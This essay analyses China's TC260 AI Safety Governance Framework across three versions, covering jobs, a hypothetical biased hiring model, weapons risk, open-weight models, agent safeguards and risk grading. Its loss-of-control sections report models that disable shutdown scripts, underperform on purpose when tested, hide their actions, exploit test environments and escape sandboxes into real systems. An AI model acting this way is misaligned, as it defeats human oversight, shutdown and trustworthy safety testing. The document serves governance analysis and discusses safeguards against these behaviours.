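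Version 2.0 says that labour loses value as capital, technology and data become more important to production. The result, in the passage that Jiang quotes, is "a marked decline in demand for traditional labor". TC260 also kept the older warning about employment, childbirth and education, so the 2025 list covers both the fall in demand for workers and the unrest that officials may fear from it.

According to Jiang, TC260 warned that the "disorderly construction of computing infrastructure" was speeding up the consumption of electricity, land and water. In this wording, the problem is bad planning more than growth itself. Better planning could prevent some waste, such as half-empty data centres, but even a well-planned data centre needs electricity and often water, and people nearby may have to compete with it for both.

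Another addition in 2025, according to Sheehan and Singer, was a warning that reliance on AI tools could erode "independent learning, research, and creative capacity". This can happen even when the tools work well. For example, a student can hand in an excellent essay with AI help and learn nothing from it, and a more accurate model might make the temptation greater. Sheehan and Singer also mention new ethical risks in biology and genetics, where AI makes sensitive biological information easier to get.

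TC260 warns that users can become emotionally dependent on products with human-like interaction, which then affects how they behave. It had already touched on this in version 1.0 in 2024, where it told service providers to prevent harm to users' mental health and told users to protect minors from addiction. In version 3.0, TC260 extends the concern to robots that provide company or care. People may mistake these robots for humans, and the robots may cross people's physical boundaries or manipulate those who depend on them. TC260 adds that responsibility is often unclear, so there may be no basis for holding anyone to account after an accident. China now also has binding rules on human-like AI services.

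Version 3.0 keeps the class of derivative risks, and the CAC is still concerned about jobs. Global Times reports that Wang Lihong spoke of AI restructuring the economy and reducing demand for traditional labour, in wording very close to that of version 2.0.

Other parts of the government are working on how to respond to job losses from AI. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警* (2026), a Singaporean newspaper report, covers a press conference that China's state planning agency held on 3 November 2026. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, promised closer monitoring and early warning of these losses, and a social insurance system better suited to changing forms of work. The State Council, China's cabinet, called for assessments of AI's employment risks in 2025 and published a document on AI and employment in October 2026. Xu Tianchen of the Economist Intelligence Unit told the newspaper that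 official guidance on layoffs was also possible.

This division of work makes sense, because a cybersecurity standards committee can't pay unemployment benefits or retrain workers. The framework's short entry on jobs therefore isn't evidence that the government is ignoring the issue, but it also doesn't commit anyone to protecting workers.

### A hiring model that rejects applicants from one region

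Suppose a retailer buys a model to screen job applications. The developer trained it on ten years of the retailer's hiring decisions, during which managers rarely hired anyone from a certain province, so the model learns to reject people from there. The developer removed the home province column before training, but the model picks up the same pattern from school names and identity numbers, which in China begin with digits that stand for a place.

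Under version 1.0, the entry on model bias, 3.1.1(b), applies most directly because TC260 names region in it. The entry on training data applies to the old hiring decisions. The entry on labelling may also apply if the developer treated "hired" and "not hired" as labels for good and bad candidates. The entry on explainability arguably applies too, because the retailer probably can't tell why the model rejected a particular person. In version 3.0, TC260 now names the choice of features as a source of bias, which covers the developer's decision to leave schools and identity numbers in the data.

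TC260 says the developer should follow science and technology ethics before building anything, with measures that include an ethics review, expert evaluation and listening to public opinion. During development, it should assess the model for bias, improve the sampling and testing of its training data, and check the output for discrimination by region. It should then run tests on varied data, write a detailed report with plans for improvement, and be able to go back to an earlier version.

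A conscientious developer could follow this advice by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the details that reveal a province and comparing the results, which would very likely expose the fault. A less conscientious one could measure how often the model agrees with the retailer's managers and report in detail that it nearly always does. TC260 doesn't prescribe the first test or rule out the second as a quality check, so both developers could claim to have tested the model.

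Testing for bias would be harder if the bias concerned health, because the developer would need to know which applicants had which illnesses, and TC260 wants such sensitive information strictly protected. Both demands are reasonable, but Version 1.0 contains no advice on how to reconcile them.

TC260 says the company that supplies the service should "prepare explanatory plans when AI decisions exert significant impact", and losing a job opportunity is surely a significant impact. But the supplier's customer is the retailer, and TC260 doesn't say the explanation has to reach the applicant.

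The retailer itself has few duties under version 1.0. TC260 reserves its demanding advice for users in key areas, such as government departments and organisations that affect public health and safety. It advises them, for example, to audit their AI systems regularly and not to leave decisions entirely to AI. An ordinary retailer counts as a general user, and the guidelines for that group mostly cover choosing a reputable provider, protecting one's own data and avoiding excessive use. A rejected applicant therefore has better protection on paper at a public hospital than at a shop.

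The later versions may narrow this gap, because their advice on operating AI systems applies to any employer that runs one. The logs that version 2.0 recommends could help an investigator work out what the model did with each job application.

The applicant may not know that a model rejected her. TC260 calls for labels on AI output and general disclosure of how AI products work, but it doesn't ask employers to tell applicants that AI made or shaped a decision. If she suspects it, she could complain. Section 5.9 of version 1.0 calls for "a mechanism for handling public complaints and reports on AI risks and hazards". TC260 doesn't say who should run the mechanism, how quickly they should answer complaints, or whether they have to answer.

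Her complaint might still do some good, for example by leading a regulator to examine the model and the developer to fix it for later applicants. But she herself gets no right to the reasons, to a second decision by a person, or to compensation. She would have to find those rights in some other law, and Sheehan and Singer found that discrimination has been secondary to control of political content in China's binding AI rules.

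### Participation, remedies, audits and scrutiny of institutions

Critics who focus on AI's present harms usually want a say for affected people, remedies for people who are harmed, outside audits, and scrutiny of the institutions that use AI as well as the companies that build it. TC260 offers something on each of these, but mostly in ways that leave the developer or the institution in charge.

TC260 tells developers to listen to public opinion and exchange ideas with the "potential target audience" as early as the analysis of requirements. This is better than consulting people after launch, because criticism can still change the product or stop it. But the target audience for hiring software is personnel departments, so a developer could consult them without talking to any job applicants. The framework itself has a similar gap, as Sheehan and Singer mention no trade unions or groups for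 disabled people among its contributors.

TC260 could have made stronger demands, such as those in *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均* (2026), a Chinese-language opinion article by Wang Yan and Wu Yijun, two researchers at Boston University. The article proposes that companies building data centres negotiate agreements with local communities. These would cover public facilities, help with residents' bills, and local hiring and training. The companies would also publish how well they kept the agreements.

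Ethics review is probably the most promising safeguard in the text for people who can't take part themselves. TC260 tells developers to carry out these reviews and calls for common standards for them. In the hiring example, a reviewer might have asked why the retailer wanted to copy its old decisions, a question that filtering the data wouldn't address. But version 1.0 doesn't require reviewers to be independent of the developer or projects to stop after a bad verdict.

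TC260 could have recommended remedies, such as an appeal to a human decision-maker, even though only a law can give someone the right to compensation. It already recommends many other things that it has no power to create, including registration of powerful AI systems and an international institution under the United Nations. It does recommend that service providers check developers' statements of responsibility, so that blame can be traced through every model in a product. This could help a court or a regulator later, once someone has found a legal basis for a claim.

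Version 1.0 relies heavily on organisations to examine themselves, with developers testing their own models and users in key areas auditing their own systems. The assessment system Li Yangchun described for version 3.0 would be a clear improvement because it adds outside verification and spot checks by regulators. It isn't clear that the outside verifiers would look for discrimination, which wasn't among the missing tests Wang Zhiwei listed in 央广网's report.

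Wang and Wu also want third-party audits where necessary, and they are stricter about human oversight. They argue that a person who only clicks "confirm" on a screen hasn't reviewed anything, and that a reviewer must be qualified and able to judge independently and take over. They would also hold the company's chief executive responsible for how it deploys AI, so the retailer couldn't blame the algorithm.

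TC260 gives some guidance to institutions that use AI. It names government departments among the users in key areas, and says these users should assess the "long-term and potential impacts" of AI before using it, supervise what it does and keep it under human control. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes version 1.0 as applying mainly to the private sector and not to government, which is fair for most of the text but not for this guidance.

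A department that took the assessment seriously might decide not to use a system at all, an option that critics of AI's present harms often want institutions to consider. But the department makes the assessment itself and doesn't have to publish it. The warning in 3.2.4(a) about sorting people by their behaviour and social status makes no exception for the state's own use of AI, though it doesn't mention government agencies either.

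## Where do weapons misuse and loss of control stand?

TC260 has listed weapons misuse and loss of human control since the framework's first version, but its treatment of loss of control has changed much more. In 2024 it wrote one sentence about runaway AI as a future risk, and in 2026 it described models that had reportedly disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. Its practical advice has also become more concrete, especially for organisations that use AI agents.

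### Weapons as a "real-world" risk, runaway AI as an "ethical" one

In version 1.0, TC260 lists help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons under "Real-world risks". Entry 3.2.2(c) covers AI that makes it much easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" these weapons, as well as missiles. This includes practical help as well as dangerous facts. Someone with a published recipe for a toxin may still fail in the laboratory, and an assistant that explains what went wrong might help them more than the recipe did.

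TC260 suggests three measures that bear on this risk:

- Developers should keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training sets (4.1.2(c)).
- AI systems should lose features that people might abuse, and stay within a preset scope (4.2.2(a)).
- It should become easier to trace what people finally use an AI system for (4.2.2(b)).

The second and third measures can catch some of what the first lets through. But TC260 doesn't say which data count as sensitive, which is hard to decide because much of the biology used to develop biological weapons is also used to develop vaccines. A broad filter would make the model worse for medical researchers, while a narrow one would leave in material useful to an attacker. The table at the end of the document also omits the data filter from the weapons row, so a developer who relied on the table would miss it.

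The framework puts loss of control under "Ethical risks", after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. Entry 3.2.4(c), "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future", lists AI "autonomously acquiring external resources, conducting self-replication", becoming self-aware, seeking external power and trying to take control from humans.

Evaluators can test for some of these. For example, they can put a model in a closed environment and see whether it tries to copy itself to another machine. There is no agreed test for self-awareness, and an AI system doesn't need it to escape control, so a developer who waited for signs of consciousness could miss the danger. A program instructed to keep a service running might copy itself because a second copy makes the service more reliable.

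The only technical countermeasure in the table for this entry is 4.2.4(b), which calls for "high-efficient emergency management and control measures" in AI systems used in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure. TC260 doesn't describe the measures. They also apply only to systems already in use in key sectors, so they wouldn't cover a model that escaped from its developer's test environment.

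The emergency controls in paragraph 4.2.4(b) are better suited to the failures described in entry 3.2.2(a), on economic and social security. There TC260 also uses the phrase "loss of control", but for systems such as self-driving cars that fail because of improper use or an outside attack. In such cases, a hospital or a power company can switch to manual operation while engineers repair the fault. The controls are much less suited to an AI system that is actively working against the people trying to stop it.

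Other parts of version 1.0 help a little. TC260 asks developers for "effective and reliable alignment algorithms", meaning methods that keep a model's behaviour in line with human values and intentions. It recommends testing models in sandboxes (isolated environments) and calls for emergency plans and drills. But it doesn't tell anyone to test whether a model can copy itself, gain resources or help to make a weapon.

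### Version 2.0: a sudden leap, and a switch to stop it

TC260 gave loss of control much more prominence in September 2025, when it added a governance principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. It explained in the preface that AI had advanced "beyond expectation" over the previous year. Jiang reports that its two examples were powerful reasoning models and small, efficient open models that are easy to deploy.

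The scenario itself also changed. TC260 now said it couldn't exclude "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence", after which AI might gain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Apart from the leap, the list is nearly the same as in 2024.

If a model's abilities grow slowly, its developer can notice that it is getting better at copying itself and add safeguards in time, but after a sudden leap the developer has to rely on the safeguards already in place. The scenario is therefore a reason to prepare early, even for those who think a leap is unlikely.

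Version 2.0 has more specific safeguards than version 1.0. Sheehan and Singer quote the first principle in its new appendix on trustworthy AI, which calls for a human control system at critical stages so that people keep "the final decision-making authority". TC260 also suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker normally cuts a system off when it crosses a preset limit, such as a maximum number of payments per minute. One-click control presumably lets a person stop the system immediately.

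Both ideas are sensible, but a switch only works if someone notices the problem, the switch reaches every running copy of the AI system, and the system can't interfere with it. Final human decisions also have limits, because someone who has to approve hundreds of actions an hour will probably approve most of them without much thought.

TC260 also gave a more realistic account of the weapons risk in 2025. It acknowledged that models learn from broad datasets that may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Sheehan and Singer say this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in such dual-use knowledge. TC260 also warned about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents to write its answer. Extremists or terrorists could use this to get knowledge that the model never learned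 in training.

One countermeasure Sheehan and Singer quote is to exclude sensitive weapons data from training. TC260 had already recommended this in almost the same words in 2024, but by its own account it is no longer enough. Filtering training data doesn't affect documents the model looks up after training, so a developer would also need to control what the search tool can reach and what the model does with the results.

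### Is loss of control still an ethical risk?

Version 1.0 listed loss of control as an application risk under the "ethical" heading. Jiang places version 2.0's warning about a sudden leap among the new derivative risks, along with job losses and pressure on resources. TC260 keeps escape from human control among the derivative risks in version 3.0.

The introduction to the 2026 risk list mentions escape last, after the effects on society and ethics, and with the word "even" (甚至). This suggests that TC260 sees escape as more serious than the other effects. But neither the introduction nor Jiang's article makes clear whether escape still falls under an "ethical" sub-heading within the derivative class, so we can safely say only that the class has changed.

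### How Hong and Wang read the 2025 version

Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity at the Beijing Institute of Technology, and Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, each wrote a commentary that treats loss of control as central to version 2.0. Wang's appeared on the CAC's official website.

According to Jiang, Hong explained the new principle as a guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development. Sheehan and Singer report that he counted the discussion of extreme risks among the most important updates. In his view, it brought existential risks, including the use of AI to build weapons of mass destruction, into policy considerations. A Reuters report in The Straits Times describes an expert interpretation on the CAC's website that uses the phrase "AI breaking loose" and explains the principle in nearly the same terms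 as Hong.

Wang went further, calling the revision a "major leap" in governance logic. He said the framework's core aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. It now covered more than familiar subjects such as harmful content, he said, and aimed to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

Both men overstate how much was new in version 2.0, since weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI were already on the list in 2024. Version 2.0 gave them more prominence by making it a principle of the whole document to prevent loss of control. Wang's claim about the core aim is also hard to reconcile with version 3.0, in which TC260 still calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

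The commentaries are still useful evidence. Experts who explain a document on the regulator's website are unlikely to choose an emphasis that the regulator dislikes, and Wang chose to emphasise human survival. The framework's text has also shifted toward this emphasis. In 2024, principle 1.1 included a promise of timely action on risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By 2026, TC260 had added risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展), as well as a promise to study shared international rules on catastrophic AI risks.

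The Straits Times reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that the authorities should pay close attention to both intrinsic and derivative risks, and that AI should "always remain under human control". TC260 used almost the same phrase in version 3.0 two months later. This suggests that concern about loss of control extends beyond a few experts on the drafting team, though it doesn't show how much the government would give up to prevent it.

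### Open-weight models

Most of TC260's measures against misuse depend on a company that runs the model and can refuse a request, trace a customer or switch off the service. None of this works once someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computers, and the developer can't use a "one-click control" on a copy it doesn't know about.

Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0's technical measures against open-model risks "unsatisfying" because the measures went no further than better assessment of security flaws. But they credit TC260 with what they consider the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. Both judgements seem fair. Chinese companies are among the main publishers of open models and the government has generally supported them, so naming the danger at all was a significant step.

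TC260 comes closest to answering this criticism in version 3.0, where it admits that an open model's safeguards can be removed and are hard to repair. If anything, this strengthens the criticism. If nobody can fix a model after its release, the important decisions have to be made beforehand, and a developer needs some way to decide that a model is too dangerous to publish.

Chinese developers argue that openness helps cybersecurity because security teams can inspect and adapt an open model for defensive work. The Straits Times gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI agents that had escaped their controls broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyse the intrusion, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

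This argument is good where attackers and defenders need the same tools, but much weaker for biological weapons. A company can fix a software flaw within days of finding it, while a new pathogen may require a vaccine that takes months to develop and distribute.

TC260 may also have been reluctant to recommend limits on open models because it wants more of them. In version 1.0, it calls for AI technology to be available under open-source terms as part of its plan for a secure supply chain. Open models help Chinese companies depend less on foreign suppliers, so a rule that kept the most dangerous ones closed would hinder TC260's other aims. It could still ask for dangerous-capability tests before release, which would leave most open models unaffected.

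### Version 3.0: models that deceive their testers

TC260 no longer treats the danger as wholly in the future. In the preface to version 3.0, it writes that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development, as models learn, optimise and improve themselves recursively. It adds that the speed and direction of this progress may go beyond what humans can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance.

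In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next system faster. One concern is that people have less time to test each system before the next one arrives. Concordia AI gave a similar warning in July 2026 in a report on 47 leading models, which was covered by HK01. The report found that AI had begun to improve itself recursively, and that some cycles of hypothesis, experiment and analysis had shrunk from years to days.

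The clearest change is a new entry, 2.1.1(d), which adds behaviour that departs from expectations to the inherent risks of models. TC260 warns that a model may break rules to complete a task. It may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safety protections, deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

A text box gives three examples from what TC260 calls industry reports:

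- Some models refused to stop after a user told them to shut down. They changed or disabled the shutdown script and went on with the task.
- Some models recognised that they were in a test, then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some models exploited weaknesses in a test environment to improve their scores, broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems.

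TC260 concludes that such behaviour could make safety limits fail, allow models to evade human intervention and make safety tests less reliable. Unreliable tests are a serious problem for AI governance, because a regulator who relies on the results needs to know that the model didn't deliberately do badly.

TC260 gives no names, dates or references for these reports, which makes them hard to check. The third example resembles the intrusion at Hugging Face. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. A Chinese developer who reads the box can't tell whether TC260 means only foreign models, and a named Chinese example would have made the warning harder to ignore.

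The entry also improves on the 2024 text because TC260 now explains bad behaviour as a result of pursuing a task or goal, without mentioning self-awareness. This is closer to how many safety researchers understand the problem. A model that has learned to finish tasks cannot finish them if it is switched off, so it may disable the switch. Engineers can test for this without settling questions about consciousness.

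TC260 applies the same idea to cyberattacks in entry 2.2.3(c), warning that an agent with a legitimate task may break the rules, form an intention to attack and carry out the attack on its own. In severe cases, this could cause widespread incidents without warning. According to a second text box, developers give agents access to networks, programs and files, and if the limits on the model, its isolation and the monitoring are all too weak, faulty reasoning can lead directly to real actions. TC260 adds that in studies and tests, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and connected to outside networks.

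Two neighbouring entries cover attacks by people. The first says that users can launch a complex attack by describing it in ordinary language, or even build autonomous cyber weapons. The second says that defences based on fixed rules and known attack patterns may fail against attacks that adapt. In version 1.0, cyber weapons shared an entry with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. TC260 now says more about how AI changes both attack and defence.

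Loss of control therefore appears in all three classes of version 3.0:

| Version | Class | What TC260 describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Application, under "ethical" risks | Future AI that copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take control |
| 2.0 | Derivative | A sudden leap in intelligence, followed by similar behaviour |
| 3.0 | Inherent | Models that deceive testers, take permissions or refuse instructions |
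| 3.0 | Application | Agents that misunderstand goals or start cyberattacks on their own |
| 3.0 | Derivative | AI that escapes human control |

This arrangement has a clear benefit, because a company might reasonably leave the fate of humanity to governments but can't reasonably leave them to deal with its own model disabling a shutdown script. Officials have also connected loss of control to how companies' models behave. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, Wang Lihong of the CAC called on 1 September 2026 for particular vigilance about leading models that escape sandboxes and attack real production systems.

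### The agent appendix, step by step

The appendix on agents has the most practical advice on control. To see what each step can prevent, suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers.

The company first gives the agent its own identity, so that it doesn't work through an employee's account. If a strange payment appears, investigators can see whether the agent or a person made it, and the company can block the agent without locking anyone else out. OhmyNews notes that China already has a standard for agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, and that the appendix extends the approach to an agent's whole life cycle.

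Next, under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the permissions it needs. It might read invoices and prepare payments, but have no power to change a supplier's bank details. A legal commentary from Mondaq gives the example of an administrator's agent that keeps login credentials in its memory. An ordinary user could persuade that agent to create an unauthorised account. With narrower permissions, the same trick would achieve much less.

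A person must approve high-risk operations, such as a large payment to a new supplier. This is a good safeguard, but the person often relies on information from the agent to decide. In an example from Mondaq, a compromised finance assistant recommends an urgent payment for a forged invoice, and a manager trusts its explanation and approves the transfer. Calling the supplier on a known number would be a better check than asking the assistant for more detail.

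OhmyNews doesn't describe a monitoring step in its summary of the appendix, but TC260 treats monitoring as essential elsewhere in version 3.0. Principle 1.5 calls for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and the box on cyberattacks lists weak real-time monitoring among the conditions for disaster. In a May 2026 policy, Chinese regulators also asked developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. For the payments agent, the company could record every tool the agent uses and stop it when it contacts an unfamiliar server. These records should come from a system that the agent can't edit, since TC260 reports that some models conceal their actions.

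When the company retires the agent, it withdraws the agent's credentials and ends any remaining processes. An old agent with a working password is an easy target for an attacker, and there may be nobody watching it. The company should also confirm from outside the agent that it has stopped, because models have reportedly disabled their shutdown scripts in some cases.

Most of these measures work whatever the reason for the agent's behaviour, which is their main advantage. An agent that can't change bank details will do less damage whether a criminal has hijacked it, it has misunderstood its instructions or it has learned to deceive. The company can benefit from the measures without first solving alignment.

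Least privilege is only as strong as the software that enforces it. An agent that is very good at finding security flaws may gain permissions that nobody gave it, as TC260 recognises in its entry on model behaviour. The appendix also seems to be mainly for organisations that use agents, so it would give less protection against a dangerous model still inside its developer's laboratory.

### Thresholds, required tests and reasons to stop

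A developer also needs to know when a model has become too dangerous to release or to develop further. Some AI safety frameworks set capability thresholds for this. For example, a framework might require the developer to add certain protections or stop if a particular test shows that a model gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025, is a Chinese example.

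The closest thing in version 1.0 is in section 5.1, where TC260 calls for registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and protecting them throughout their life cycle. But TC260 gives no number for the threshold and no way to measure reasoning capacity. A developer whose system crosses the threshold also isn't required to stop anything.

Version 1.0 is similarly vague about tests. Developers should test their models regularly and write detailed reports, but they choose the objectives and methods themselves. A developer could follow all this advice without checking whether its model helps with weapons. TC260 also doesn't specify any test result that should delay a release.

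The later versions add ways to stop a system that is already running, especially circuit breakers, and version 3.0 describes dangerous behaviour. However, the new entries on model behaviour, agents and autonomous cyberattacks don't specify how much of it is unacceptable. If a model disables its shutdown script in one test out of a thousand, a developer can't tell from the entry whether to release it.

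OhmyNews explains this difference from the American debate by arguing that American proposals, such as developer audits, kill switches and a ban on superintelligence, focus on how powerful a model is, while China regulates what AI does. This describes the agent appendix well but the framework as a whole less accurately, since TC260 has worried since 2024 about what models know and can do, including their knowledge of weapons.

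Thresholds are open to reasonable objections. Tests of dangerous abilities are still immature, and a precise number can give false confidence. One of TC260's own examples, a model that deliberately performs badly in a test, could stay below any threshold. Controls on what an agent may do are useful even when nobody knows exactly how capable it is.

These objections are stronger for agents than for weapons. Permissions and human approval can limit an agent inside a company, but not a person who has downloaded an open model and wants help with a pathogen. In that case, the developer's decision whether to publish the model may be the last chance to prevent the harm. For that decision, an imperfect test with an agreed consequence would be better than general advice to assess risks.

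Chinese officials seem to want better testing. In 央广网's report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that tests would keep up with changes in the technology, with regular assessments and emergency tests throughout the process. Outlook India reports that China relies on developers' obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. China hasn't proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which the American developer Anthropic has advocated.

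But much of this testing does not exist yet. At the launch of version 3.0, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China urgently needed routine professional tests of safety guardrails, the protections that stop a model from giving dangerous help. TC260 had first warned two years earlier that AI could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction.

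## How does the framework decide which risks are graver?

The framework does not rank the risks it lists. TC260 groups the nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 by type, so an inspector with time to check only three couldn't tell from the list which to choose. Sheehan and Singer say a key open question is how the Communist Party ranks these risks.

TC260 has instead developed a way to grade AI systems by where they are used, how capable they are and how widely people use them. This can rank one product above another, but it doesn't determine whether discrimination is worse than a leak of personal data.

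### Version 1.0: grading and registration without numbers

In section 5.1 of version 1.0, TC260 proposes to classify and grade AI systems by their features, functions and application scenarios, and to base testing on the resulting risk levels, but it doesn't name any levels. This was normal in China at the time. A law article, *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理* (2024) (roughly, "graded governance of AI under the principle of reducing risk"), found that the idea of graded AI governance was taking shape in China but that nobody had written the specific rules. It recommended learning from the European Union's AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on higher-risk systems.

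The registration proposal in section 5.1 covers systems above the capability threshold as well as systems used in specific industries and sectors. Having two conditions is sensible because a fairly weak model that helps to run a power grid would have to register because of how it is used, and a very strong model would have to register even if its developer hadn't yet found a use for it. But the framework gives no figure for the threshold and no list of sectors, so a company can't tell whether the proposal applies to it.

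Registration is also a light measure. In *论风险分级分类规制的法治化*, a paper on risk grading across Chinese administrative law, Nankai University law professor Song Hualin (2025) recommends licences and bans for high-risk activities and filing with a regulator for low-risk ones. TC260's proposal is close to this kind of filing. TC260 doesn't say who would check that registered systems are well protected, or what would happen if one wasn't.

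TC260 advises users in key areas, such as government departments, to "conduct risk assessments and grading" themselves before they adopt AI. These users know their own work well, but a department that has already bought a system has a reason to grade its risk as low.

The table at the end of version 1.0 assigns graded management to all 13 application risks, from information cocoons to runaway AI, and to none of the inherent risks. It therefore doesn't assign it to model bias, though a biased model is surely more serious in a hospital than in a game.

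### Versions 2.0 and 3.0: three factors and five levels

Version 2.0 turned the proposal into a scheme. According to SESEC, TC260 grades risk by three factors: the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of application. There are five levels:

1. Low risk
2. Moderate risk
3. Considerable risk
4. Major risk
5. Extremely serious risk

The scheme was tentative at first. MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025), a summary by a regulatory news service, describes how version 2.0 "explores" strategies for grading. Sheehan and Singer found the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and noted that TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it. A health regulator probably knows better than a cybersecurity committee which uses of AI endanger patients. But "major risk" may then come to mean different things in medicine and banking,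 and nobody could use the levels to compare the two.

Version 3.0 keeps the three factors and makes them more prominent. TC260 now includes them in principle 1.2, where the 2024 text didn't mention grading, and says that countermeasures should follow from the grade. The Chinese list of factors ends with 等, which can mean "and so on", so assessors may be free to consider others. Appendix 1 sets out the grading principles in three pages. The five levels and the request to sector regulators date from 2025, although OhmyNews presents the levels and the detailed rules for each industry as additions in version 3.0. The 2026 version seems mostly to change the emphasis. 央广网 likewise reports that it puts more weight on grading and on matching measures to the level of risk.

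TC260's three factors are indirect signs of the two quantities that usually define risk, the probability of harm and its severity. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the two, according to *Risk levels* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Song similarly describes risk as, in a sense, the total damage from dangerous events multiplied by their probability. The application scenario helps indicate severity, and the scale of use helps indicate how many people a fault could reach. The level of intelligence could affect both severity and probability, because a more capable system can do more damage and may be harder to predict.

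These factors have a practical advantage because a regulator can count a product's users before anyone comes to harm, while the probability of a new kind of accident is often a guess. But none of the three covers safeguards, so a well-protected system and a badly protected one would get the same grade if they had the same abilities, users and purpose.

### Grading a companion chatbot and a laboratory's agent

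Suppose a company offers a companion chatbot to 20 million people, many of whom talk to it every evening. Suppose also that an AI laboratory uses a highly capable agent, only internally, to write and test code for its next model.

The framework specifies which factors an assessor should consider but leaves most of the rest to the assessor's judgement. The grades in this table are also judgements, based on the three factors and the names of the levels. Applying the principles in appendix 1 or a sector's own rules could lead to different grades.

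| Factor | Companion chatbot | Laboratory agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | Judgement: entertainment, or something close to mental health care | Judgement: ordinary software work, or research that could create dangerous AI |
| Level of intelligence | Judgement: probably middling, since conversation needs no unusual abilities | High, because the example assumes it |
| Scale of application | High by any reasonable count | Low by number of users; judgement if the assessor counts copies or actions |
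| Suggested grade | Considerable; major if many users are children | Major |

The hardest part of assessing the chatbot is deciding what its application scenario is. The company may describe it as entertainment, but some users will tell it about depression or ask it whether to leave a husband. TC260's own warnings about emotional dependence support treating the scenario as more serious than entertainment. An assessor who accepted the company's description, however, could reasonably rate the risk no higher than "moderate".

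The chatbot's level of intelligence can be hard to grade if the company built it on one of the strongest models available, because an assessor has to decide whether to count all of the model's abilities or only those the product uses. Counting only the abilities in use makes sense if users can't reach the others, but people often find ways around such limits.

Scale is the misleading factor for the laboratory's agent. The agent has one user, which suggests a low grade, but the laboratory might run a thousand copies at once, and harm from an agent can reach beyond its users. TC260 recognises this in its entry on autonomous cyberattacks, but the three named factors don't include the safeguards that matter there, such as permissions, isolation and monitoring. A grade of "considerable" might be fair if the agent has tight permissions and strong isolation, while "extremely serious" might be fair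 if it has open internet access and nobody monitors it.

The result also depends heavily on how the assessor combines the factors. As an illustration, score each factor from 1 to 5, in the order scenario, intelligence, scale. The chatbot might get 3, 2 and 5, and the agent 3, 5 and 1. These scores and the methods below are invented, but all three methods are common ways to combine scores:

| Method | Chatbot | Agent |
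|---|---|---|
| Average of the three scores | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Cube root of the three scores multiplied together | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Highest single score | 5 | 5 |

People who agree on the facts could therefore grade the agent anywhere from about the middle of the scale to the top. Multiplication lowers the grade because one small number reduces the product. That is a poor method here because the number of users is a weak guide to how far the damage could spread. For the same reason, the suggested grade of "major" is based mainly on the agent's abilities.

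Chinese developers have begun to write grading schemes of their own, and one of them suits the laboratory better. In December 2026 the AI company DeepSeek published a policy that sorts its unreleased models into three tiers, L1 to L3. It names cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control as the main dangers, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The tiers depend on how a model compares with its rivals, as a Chinese technology site explains in IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*:

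- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer them as a service and publish their weights.
- L2 models match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the global frontier. Before release, they need an analysis against the company's safety red lines, strict mitigation and explicit approval. Before publishing the weights, DeepSeek must also test the model without its guardrails and consider a staged release.
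- L3 models match or exceed the global frontier. DeepSeek won't publish their weights unless it can show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

Unlike the three factors, this policy takes safeguards into account, because the L3 test concerns the risk that remains after them. It also attaches consequences to each tier. But because the scale is relative, a model could drop from L3 to L1 without changing if competitors released stronger ones. That is reasonable for judging how much danger one more release adds, but less reassuring if the strongest open models are already dangerous. The companion chatbot might well be L1 under this policy, since the number of users doesn't affect the tier.

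### Whose harm counts, and how much?

The three factors describe an AI system and its use, but not who or what could be harmed, which Principle 1.1 lists. In version 3.0, TC260 added human survival to that list and moved national security from first place to third, after the public's rights and the public interest. Neither order should be read as a ranking, since the newer one could simply run from smaller groups to larger ones, and TC260 promises timely action on all four.

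It is therefore unclear whether TC260's scheme measures harm to individuals, society, the state or humanity. A system could get a high grade because it might hurt many people a little or because it might disable a power grid. A regulator couldn't tell which from the grade alone, although the two problems need different responses.

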